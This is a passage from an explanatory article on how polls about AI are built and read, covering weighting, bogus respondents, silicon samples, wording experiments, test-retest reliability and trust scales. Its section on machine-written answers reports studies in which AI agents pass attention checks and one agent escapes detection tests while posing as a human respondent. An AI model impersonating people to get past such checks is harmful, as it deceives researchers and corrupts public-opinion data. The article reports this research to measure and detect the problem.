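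If a sample of 1,000 includes 100 people over 65, but that age group is a fifth of the population, each older person gets a weight of 2 and each of the other 900 a weight of 8/9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,111, so the design effect is 1.11 and the effective sample size is 900. Correcting the age balance therefore reduces precision by as much as losing 100 interviews would.

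Readers can estimate a survey's design effect without seeing the weights by dividing the stated margin of error by the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, then squaring the result. For Anthropic's survey, the simple random margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/51,993), or 0.43 percentage points. The stated margin is 0.6 points, so the design effect is (0.6/0.43)², or about 1.9.

| Survey | Respondents | Simple random margin | Stated margin | Design effect | Effective sample size |
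|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 1.9 | about 27,000 |
| Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | 5,119 | 1.37 | 1.6 | 1.4 | about 3,750 |
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 | 2.19 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

Anthropic rounded its margin to one decimal place, so the effective sample size could be from about 23,000 to 32,000. In either case, weighting reduced the effective sample size to roughly half the number of respondents. Much of this reduction comes from large and small states having similar sample sizes. Within New York, which had 1,902 respondents, the stated margin of 2.6 points implies a design effect of only about 1.3.

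Bryson Gillette's stated margin of error ignores weighting, so its survey for the Future of Life Institute only appears to have a design effect of 1.0. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the other two surveys, the true margin was between 2.6 and 3.1 points. This hardly affects the finding that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI now, but it matters more for small subgroups. About 300 people scored low on the survey's knowledge test, and the margin for them was probably between 6.6 and 7.9 points.

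### Why a huge sample doesn't cure bias

As the *Literary Digest*'s failed forecast showed, a huge sample can still be biased. Bias and random error combine as

typical total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose people who join YouGov's panel differ from other Americans in a way that makes one of Anthropic's percentages three points too high. The survey's standard error is about 0.3 points, so the typical total error is √(3² + 0.3²), or 3.02 points. An unbiased random sample of about 275 people would be about as accurate. With 1,000 respondents and the same bias, the total error would be about 3.4 points, so the other 51,000 interviews would reduce the error in the national figure by less than half a point.

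The three-point bias is hypothetical, but it is smaller than the average error Pew found in opt-in samples. It is also five times the stated margin, so a reader who took "±0.6" as the range of likely error would be badly misled. Most of Anthropic's conclusions would hold despite a bias of that size. Even if the share of Americans who trust AI companies to make decisions about AI were 10% or 20% rather than 15%, it would be small. The large sample was still useful for comparing states and studying small groups such as daily users.

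### Bogus respondents

Some people in opt-in samples, whom Pew calls bogus respondents, aren't trying to answer truthfully. They sign up for rewards, click through as many surveys as they can and may give a false age or ethnicity to qualify for more.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth" (Undark, *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024). A month later, Pew asked the identical question on its probability panel, and 3% of under-30s agreed. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes such gaps to bogus respondents who claim to be young. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of people who said they were Hispanic.

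Bogus respondents can skew poll results toward positive answers as well as add noise. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. It classed 4% to 7% of interviews from opt-in sources as bogus, compared with 1% from panels recruited by address. Of the bogus respondents, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law that Trump had tried to repeal. Some seemed to think they were reviewing a product. Common quality checks missed most of them, since 84% passed a question designed to catch inattentive respondents.

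Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tried stronger checks on 11,114 people from an opt-in marketplace whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. The survey included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had, and 18% failed at least one of the four. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions.

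Removing people who failed these questions cut that share to 1%, but partly because the method is designed to remove people who say yes too often. The order of the answer options provides better evidence, because it shouldn't affect careful respondents. Putting an option first raised the share who chose it by seven points on average before screening and by three points afterwards. Keeping only people whom the researchers could find in voter records instead increased the effect to nine points, mainly because this removed many honest people who had refused to give their names.

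Screening out bogus respondents did not always improve the estimate. The full sample had Trump and Harris tied at 48%, close to the actual result, but every screening method gave Harris a lead of three to seven points. The sincere respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had hidden this by claiming to have voted for the winner. An opt-in poll can therefore match a known result because two errors cancel out, and those errors may not cancel on other questions.

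The effect on any single percentage is easy to calculate. If a share *b* of respondents answer carelessly and a share *q* of those say yes, while a share *p* of everyone else says yes, the poll will report

b × q + (1 − b) × p

Suppose 8% of respondents answer yes or no at random and 5% of the rest hold a certain view. The poll will show 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.086, or 8.6%, which makes the view look about 1.7 times as common as it is. A view held by 64% of the rest would come out at 62.9%. If the careless 8% always said yes, the two results would be 12.6% and 66.9%.

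Careless answers therefore distort rare views far more than common ones. Anthropic found that each of the 20 harms on its list worried at least a quarter of respondents. If 8% had carelessly ticked every harm, a reported 25% would fall to about 18% among careful respondents, while the 64% for job losses would fall only to 61%. This calculation is only an illustration, because Pew's figures come from other opt-in sources and may be too high for YouGov's panel.

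### The puzzle of the self-declared experts

Careless answering may explain an odd result in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Support for unrestricted AI development was 52% among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, and 46% among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. It was also high, at 39%, among people who scored badly on the test of what AI can already do.

Bryson Gillette treats these answers as sincere. It infers that people familiar with the technology are more open to unrestricted development, and that people who know little about AI's abilities have milder concerns and rely more on the companies for guidance. Both explanations are believable. Someone who works in AI may want the industry to grow, and someone who has never heard that AI can deceive people has one less reason to restrict it.

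Another possibility is that some people in both groups were clicking without reading. A respondent who says yes to everything would claim to be an expert and would support unrestricted development along with every other approach. Someone who clicks at random would usually fail the test. The test had 16 questions with six answers each, so if only one answer counted as correct, guessing would get fewer than three right on average.

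False claims of belonging to a group distort results most when the group is rare. Suppose that 1% of careful respondents work in AI and that 8% of the sample answers a yes-or-no question about it at random. About 4% of the sample would then be careless respondents who said they worked in AI, and only 0.9% would be careful respondents who actually did, so about four in five people recorded as AI workers would not be.

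A few careless respondents could also have produced the result for low scorers. If 25% of the careful low scorers supported unrestricted development and about 19% of all low scorers said yes to everything, support in the group would reach 39%. Low scorers were 15% of the sample, so these careless respondents would make up less than 3% of the whole sample, provided they all scored badly.

Some of the survey's other results fit this explanation. The low scorers included many young and Hispanic respondents, the groups that bogus respondents most often claim to belong to. The shares of low scorers who called each of seven benefits a good reason to develop expert-level AI also varied less, from 54% to 68%, compared with 54% to 91% for high scorers. Random clicking would narrow the range in this way, but so would honest uncertainty. However, 29% of low scorers said they had never used AI tools,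 which people who say yes to everything would not claim.

Bryson Gillette could test the explanation by removing people who supported both an immediate pause and unrestricted development, then checking whether the pattern remained. The published method note mentions no check for careless answers. If many low scorers were careless, their lack of caution is weaker evidence that the survey's description of superhuman AI did not frighten uninformed people. Removing them would probably raise the headline figure of 64% slightly, since they were less cautious than everyone else.

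### Machine-written answers

AI systems can now answer surveys far more convincingly than a careless person does. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, published in *PNAS*, Westwood (2025) reports that an AI agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. People could also use such agents to shift a poll's result deliberately.

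This shows that AI agents can pass as respondents, but it doesn't show how many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish agents that answer alone from people who ask a chatbot for help. *PNAS* rejected their reply. One author works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

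Prolific also funded a study of how common the problem is, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably machine-written. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was 16%. Westwood objected that outside researchers could not check Prolific's detection tool.

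Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published tests for detecting AI agents that answer surveys. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the one that used Mechanical Turk. It was 8.6% on Verasight, which has polled Americans on AI, and YouGov was not tested. These rates are rough, since the researchers tested only 76 to 205 respondents per platform, and some who failed may have been humans pasting in text. One agent, built with full knowledge of the tests, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. This kind of fraud is therefore unprofitable today, though it could make money if AI became much cheaper to run.

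Polls about AI may be especially vulnerable to contamination. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and those who failed the tests rated it much more ethical than those who passed. Including their answers could therefore make the public look friendlier to AI, at least on questions like this one.

The financial incentive is much weaker in a probability panel. In Pew Research Center's example, someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month from opt-in panels. A member of Pew's panel has one account and earns about $22 a month. That member could still ask a chatbot for help but could not flood the survey with fake respondents.

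### Silicon samples

Some companies now use AI to replace respondents openly. In a silicon sample, a language model receives a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and predicts that person's answers. The researcher repeats this with many descriptions and adds up the results. The method is attractive because fewer people now answer polls and reaching them costs more, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026).

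Recent tests of AI-simulated survey respondents have been mostly discouraging. Joshua Clinton and Jennifer Larson found that ChatGPT could sometimes reproduce broad averages but gave answers that varied too little, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*. In a February 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, every model tested overestimated how favourably Americans saw Kamala Harris. Pew's experiments and other studies found that models stereotype groups and have more trouble representing Republicans than Democrats. Verasight, which makes its money from surveying humans, ran four studies and called the results of the first three largely discouraging in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

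Defenders reply that many of these tests give the model too little information. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes earlier work in which models asked to answer as members of a demographic group moved only modestly closer to that group's real opinions. The paper argues that age, race and similar traits are often not enough to predict what someone thinks, and adds moral values and other attitudes to each profile. The criticism is fair, since two 45-year-old nurses in Ohio can have very different opinions. But researchers would have to survey real people to learn their values, so richer profiles would help extend a survey more than replace one.

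Silicon samples are also badly suited to measuring trust in AI companies. A model has no information about how people reacted to events after its training unless someone supplies it, and many of the polls on slowing AI followed weeks of unusual news. The model may also come from one of the companies the questions are about. Simulating more respondents would not help. With a million of them, a researcher could report a margin of error of 0.1 points, but that margin would reflect only how much the model's answers vary, not how far they are from the public's.

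## Experiments that change the wording or the information

A split-ballot experiment separates the effect of a question's wording from the effects of when it was asked and who answered. The pollster divides one sample at random and gives each group a different version of the question. Because the split is random, the groups should hold the same opinions on average, so any gap in their answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. Researchers can vary the policy in a question the same way, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does with options for regulating AI.

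These experiments need large samples. If a pollster splits 1,000 people into halves and about 60% of them support a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is six points. A change in wording that really shifts support by five points would often go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the pollster needs about 1,500 people in each half.

### Forbidding and not allowing

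In one of the best-known wording experiments, reported by Donald Rugg in 1941, pollsters asked one group of Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and asked a comparable group whether the country should "forbid" them. Among people with an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers have the same practical result.

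Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986) that people who don't much care about an issue tend to say no to both questions, because allowing and forbidding both sound like taking a stand. If so, the 21-point gap reflects indifference more than confusion.

Polls about superintelligence also use verbs of different strength. In September 2026, 58% of voters said that companies "should not" build it, but they might not all agree that the government should forbid it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a gap of this kind for AI with subjective experience, based on about 360 responses from the public to each item. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing that governments should discourage the development of such AI (+0.30, where zero is neutral), but not that they should ban it (−0.13). Discouragement is a milder policy than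 a ban, so respondents may have been reacting to the policy and not just the verb.

A majority can support a policy even when the question uses a harsh verb such as "ban". Sentience Institute, an American research organization, surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 in a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But support was similar for bans on data centres large enough to train such AI (64%), sentient AI (70%), AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%), so some respondents may have been agreeing with bans in general.

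The same survey gives a rough measure of this acquiescence. About 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the question was about opposing it, 37% opposed it. These shares add up to 108%. If *a* is the percentage who would agree with both positions and *d* the percentage who would agree with neither, then

71 + 37 = 100 + a − d

so a = 8 + d. Apart from sampling error, at least 8% of people would agree both that they support the regulation and that they oppose it. The 34-point gap between support and opposition is more trustworthy than either figure, because people who agree with everything add the same amount to both. A reader who saw only the 71%, and assumed that everyone else was opposed, would put the gap at 42 points.

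### The pause question in 2023

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and pollsters asked about it in several ways. The results describe opinion three years ago, but they are still useful as tests of wording.

YouGov split the respondents in its second poll that April into three equal groups and gave each a different version of the question. Support for a pause ranged only from 58% to 61%. Even when the question briefly stated the case against a pause, 60% were in favour and 21% opposed. But each group had only about 330 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups was more than seven points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

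Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from the AIMS survey. Support for the pause was 69.1% when the question gave its supporters' view and 65.9% when it gave its critics' view. If half the sample read each version, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

According to the Sentience Institute, the AI Policy Institute asked a short and a more detailed version of a question about the speed of AI development. The share who preferred to slow down was 72% in both, but the share who wanted to speed up rose from 8% in the short version (*Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches*) to 15% in the detailed one. The extra detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favor speeding up.

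Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, went further in trying to make the pause question neutral. YouGov had told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote "some" technology leaders instead and added that others disagreed. They surveyed 2,444 people through Prolific on 14 April and used a statistical model to adjust the answers to represent the US population. They found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Their employer, the think tank Rethink Priorities, paid for the poll.

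Elsey and Moss suggest that the neutral wording may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. Extra room for neutral answers explains only part of the difference, because even among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause, compared with 74% in YouGov's version with a counterargument. But the two polls used different panels, so we can't confidently attribute the remaining seven points to wording.

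Elsey and Moss also repeated questions from other polls, with very uneven results:

| Subject | Earlier poll | Elsey and Moss, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | YouGov: 58–61% support; 19–23% oppose | 51% support; 25% oppose |
| A federal agency to regulate AI as the government regulates medicines | Monmouth University: 55% in favour; 41% opposed | 70% in favour; 21% opposed |
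| Whether AI will do more good or more harm | Monmouth University: 9% more good; 41% more harm | 48% more good; 31% more harm |
| Human extinction caused by AI | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely, with no time limit | 9% at least moderately likely within 10 years; 22% within 50 years |

The public looked pessimistic about whether AI would do more good or harm in Monmouth's poll, but optimistic in Elsey and Moss's. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. It also offered fewer answer options, and 46% of its respondents chose an equal amount of good and harm, compared with 19% of Elsey and Moss's. Elsey and Moss's use of Prolific, an opt-in panel, may also have affected the results.

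In the last row, the same people were more than twice as likely to expect extinction within 50 years as within 10, which is logical. A poll with no time limit, like YouGov's, leaves each respondent to choose the period. When Elsey and Moss asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. In April 2023, a journalist could have cited a real poll to report that 44%, 22%, 9% or 4% of Americans expected AI to end humanity.

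The choice of answers mattered just as much in questions about the pace of development. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected several results from 2023. In a poll by Ipsos, 75% thought that unchecked development was a bigger risk than regulation slowing AI down. In one by Public First, which let people choose "around the same pace", 33% wanted to slow down, 39% to keep the pace and 11% to accelerate. By contrast, none of the six polls from autumn 2026 found more support for the status quo than for caution.

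### What to call the machine

Other experiments change only the name of the technology. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 English speakers, most of them British, one of ten terms for a decision-making system, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot".

The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 14% of the variation in how controllable it seemed. People thought computers and computer programs were easier to control than artificial intelligence. But when they compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or forecasting the weather, the term made no detectable difference.

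In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee. In one version, a system told him which factory machine to check. In the other, it judged his performance in a call centre from recordings of his conversations. Participants trusted the decision more and thought it fairer when the story called the system an "algorithm" rather than "artificial intelligence". With only about 90 people per term, the experiment would usually have missed differences smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

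The term had no effect on a third measure, procedural justice, which combined seven questions about matters such as bias. Langer and colleagues suggest that a word's effects may cancel out when researchers average several answers. If so, the single questions most pollsters use to measure trust are more sensitive to word choice than a longer scale would be.

The term's effect also differed between the two stories. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for judging an employee and the worst for assigning him a machine. Because the effect depends on the task, no single correction would convert answers about "algorithms" into answers about "AI".

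A newer experiment tested a broader complaint, that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote articles about chatbots and recommendation systems in two versions, one with human terms and one without. For example, where the first has nobody understanding how the models "think", the second has nobody understanding the mechanisms behind them. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans recruited through Prolific each read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions before and afterwards.

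The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including the loss of human control and AI's impact on society, and was inconclusive on the other. The experiment tested only a single sitting, so years of reading that AI "thinks" could still have an effect.

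These results are consistent if words matter most when they change what people picture. "Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" may bring different machines to mind, but a reader who already knows that an article is about chatbots pictures the same thing whether the article says chatbots "think" or "exhibit patterns".

### Warnings about extinction

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading them, people saw AI's impact on society as less positive. The Bayes factor was 147,324, meaning that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. Readers also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

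The readers blamed users and developers for harm about as much as before, and their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. The evidence on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed was inconclusive, but the researchers asked different questions before and after, which makes a change harder to detect. They also compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly.

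Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided that problem in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) by comparing people who read warnings with people who read nothing. Critics of the extinction debate often say that it distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited all 10,800 participants from Prolific.

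Participants read five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

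| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance would produce three or four apparently significant results, so they also corrected for the number of tests. Both effects in the first row remained statistically significant after the correction. An increase of 0.25 is modest, equivalent to one person in four moving up one point on the five-point scale. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was weaker and was not significant after the correction.

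The best evidence for the critics is the −0.42 in the last row, from the second study. People in that study rated the impact of immediate harms lower after reading about extinction, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third study, the estimate was slightly positive. In the second row, warnings about extinction even increased concern about immediate harms, though only the first study's result remained significant after the correction.

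Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Warnings about extinction did not reverse that order. These results don't fully settle whether talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, because critics are also concerned about politicians' attention and research budgets. A person can raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliament has limited time, and debating extinction leaves less of it for problems such as deepfakes.

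### Changing minds and moving people to act

A message can change what people believe without getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They want the public to push for AI regulation, so their test was partly preparation for a campaign.

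In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions that each asked them to pick the best and worst of four messages. The messages came from a set of 18, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

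Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people push away reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster without precedent. Their experiment did not test these explanations, though they may be right. It also relied on people's guesses about what would move them and did not measure what they did later. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could drag down the average. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero.

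The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Reading about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous, but they are still more likely to write to a politician because of a threat to their job.

Experiments with headlines and short messages show only how people react within minutes. Deliberative polls are designed to show what people would think after learning more. The organizers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing material, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, then survey them again. A comparison group that doesn't deliberate is important, because news during the event could also change people's minds.

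Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta used this method in 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave, so the results are a poor guide to what people would conclude about superintelligence. Deliberation also makes participants less typical of voters, most of whom will not have spent a weekend studying briefing papers. A government could still learn from them what an informed public might accept.

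### Which question people answer

Some people will give an opinion on a subject they can't know anything about. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the government should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when interviewers first gave them an easy way to say they had no opinion.

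These answers may not have been random. Someone who dislikes government might favour repealing any law with a dull name. Similarly, respondents who don't know what a superintelligence is can answer based on their views of new technology or large companies. Elsey and Moss raised this problem when they warned that polls on AI might be collecting "pseudo-opinions".

Spoken answers can reveal this substitution, which closed questions hide. In its spoken-answer poll of spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies first asked people how they felt about artificial intelligence. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. A pollster who offered only "positive" and "negative" would have pushed these people to choose one.

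Most interviewees had little to say about the six companies they were asked about, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. That is a reason to be cautious about polls that rank the companies or their leaders. A respondent can tick "do not trust" for each of nine names in a few seconds, but few could explain why one deserved less trust than another.

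People found it easier to talk about Elon Musk, who owns the company behind the chatbot Grok. When asked about the chatbot, they judged his ownership more by what they already thought of him than by the product itself.

Answers about military AI changed with the example given. When a question about AI in war first described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, opposition dominated the answers. The next question described the military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and the largest group of respondents supported it. Slingshot Strategies attributes the shift to the first question being abstract and the second specific.

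However, the wording of the questions also favored different answers. Respondents heard about a company's objections in the first and about the speed that AI had made possible in the second. They also answered the two in sequence. A split-ballot experiment could separate these causes by giving half the sample a specific example of AI failing in war and the other half one of it succeeding.

### Asking the same people twice

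If opinions were made up on the spot, people should give different answers when the pollster returns. The political scientist Philip Converse used this idea in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which gave the study of non-attitudes its start. He analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their party loyalty was very stable, with a correlation of about 0.7 between interviews. On several policy issues, the correlation was only 0.3 to 0.4. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and zero would mean that the first answer was no help in predicting the second.)

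Repeated polls of different people can't reveal this instability. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 30 firmly support a pause on AI, 10 firmly oppose it and 60 toss a coin each time they are asked. On average, support will be 60% in both of two polls (the 30 firm supporters plus half of the 60), so public opinion will seem steady even though about 30 people will have changed their answers. The correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.375, close to what Converse found on policy issues.

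A low correlation can also mean that people really changed their minds. Three interviews make it possible to tell the difference. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If the question is equally reliable each time, and real opinions drift gradually, then

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

When people change their minds over time, their first and third answers should be less alike than answers from neighbouring interviews. If both neighbouring correlations are 0.60 and the first and third interviews correlate at 0.54, reliability is (0.60 × 0.60)/0.54, or 0.67. Dividing 0.60 by 0.67 gives a correlation of 0.90 between real opinions at neighbouring interviews, so real opinion was fairly stable and much of the apparent change was noise. In the coin-toss example, all three correlations are 0.375, so reliability is 0.375 and nobody's real opinion has changed.

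Converse saw a similar pattern, in which answers given four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart. He concluded that many people had no real opinion. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same noise. Someone with a firm view on housing policy may still hesitate between "agree" and "agree strongly". The formula gives the same result whether the fault lies with the respondent or the question. Both explanations are plausible for polls on "powerful AI", a vague term.

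To apply the method to AI, researchers have to interview the same people more than once, which many seemingly suitable survey series don't do. Anthis and colleagues describe the AIMS survey as longitudinal, but they excluded earlier respondents from later waves, so it tracks the public as a whole rather than individuals. Hou and colleagues asked the same people twice whether AI had a positive or negative impact on society. Researchers could calculate a test-retest correlation from the answers of the 718 people who read neutral articles, but those people answered both times within an hour, so many would remember their first answer.

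Pew is in a better position because it keeps a standing panel and already asks members about AI every year. It could ask several thousand of them the same question three times, a few months apart. If the people who wanted AI to slow down gave the same answer each time, politicians would have more reason to believe that a majority really holds this view.

### What wording effects leave standing

Wording effects don't necessarily discredit polls on AI, because many people probably have only a general leaning and work out an answer when someone asks. That leaning shows up under most wordings, but the exact percentage depends on the options and examples the pollster supplies.

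On this view, the firm part of opinion is whatever survives an opposing argument, a reversed question and an easy way to avoid taking a side. The preference for slower AI development over faster survived these in 2023. It led by 57 points in the AI Policy Institute's detailed version and by 22 points in the Public First poll, where most people chose something else. Estimates of the risk of extinction were much less firm, falling from 44% to 9% between questions. The balance between good and harm was also less firm, since it changed sign.

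A firm preference for caution may still have little to do with AI. People might want any powerful new technology to arrive slowly, just as some of Bishop's respondents may have disliked any act of government. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample about the pace of AI development and the other half about the pace of gene editing. If both halves were equally keen to slow down, the polls would be measuring a general wariness of new technology rather than opinions of the companies that build AI.

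## Trust scales, company scores and comparisons between countries

Most of the polls so far measured trust with one question, so a misread word or a careless click directly affected the result. Psychologists prefer to ask each person several questions about the same subject and average the answers. They call each question an item and the set a scale. Averaging partly cancels out chance errors, and the items can cover different aspects of trust that a single question would combine.

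The value of such scales depends on how well they define trust, and researchers use the word freely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The papers used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, but only about a tenth focused on it. Artificial general intelligence, the subject closest to superintelligence, was almost absent from the empirical studies.

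### What the items are about

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust scale in 2000, before modern AI, to measure trust in automated machines. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reprints its 12 statements. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable to the machine and five are unfavourable, and researchers usually reverse the scores of those five before averaging.

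Other scales are about AI in general. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* quotes items from the 20-item General Attitudes Toward AI Scale (GAAIS). *From tools to thieves* (2025) uses a shorter index with one item each for ability, benevolence and integrity. Scales about AI companies are rarer, but *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes a three-item measure of trust in the AI industry.

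| Scale | Sample item | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 12 items | "The system is deceptive."; "I am confident in the system." | One system |
| GAAIS, 20 items | "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence" | AI in general |
| *From tools to thieves*, 3 items | "I believe that AI will be safe and secure to use." | AI in general |
| *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 3 items | Whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits" | Companies |

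Researchers can't report results from the first three scales as trust in AI developers, because people may rate a product and its maker differently. One scale for automated systems has a part on developers' intentions, but the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that researchers have concentrated on its parts about reliability and trust.

On two of the industry measure's three items, people could answer "no", "not sure" or "yes", which the researchers scored as 1, 4 and 7. Someone who answers "not sure" because they have never heard of OpenAI therefore counts as having medium trust in it.

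### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to its items agree. In its standardised form,

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k−1)·r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. When a researcher adds up k answers, the part they have in common grows with k², while the random part grows only with k. Longer scales therefore have a higher alpha even if no item is any better. With an average correlation of 0.5, three items give 1.5/2, or 0.75, and twelve give 6/6.5, or 0.92.

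This makes it risky to compare alphas without considering how many items each scale has. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports an alpha of only 0.65 for a two-item measure of how far people accept AI. Solving the formula for r̄ gives a correlation of 0.48 between the two items. Twelve items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.92, which most journals would accept without comment.

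A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one thing either. *Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* found that the scale's items fell into two groups of six, with alphas of 0.80 and 0.76, yet alpha for all 12 items was 0.84. The formula for alpha implies that the average correlation between items was lower across the whole scale (0.30) than within either group (0.40 and 0.35). Alpha was still higher for the whole scale because it also rises with the number of items.

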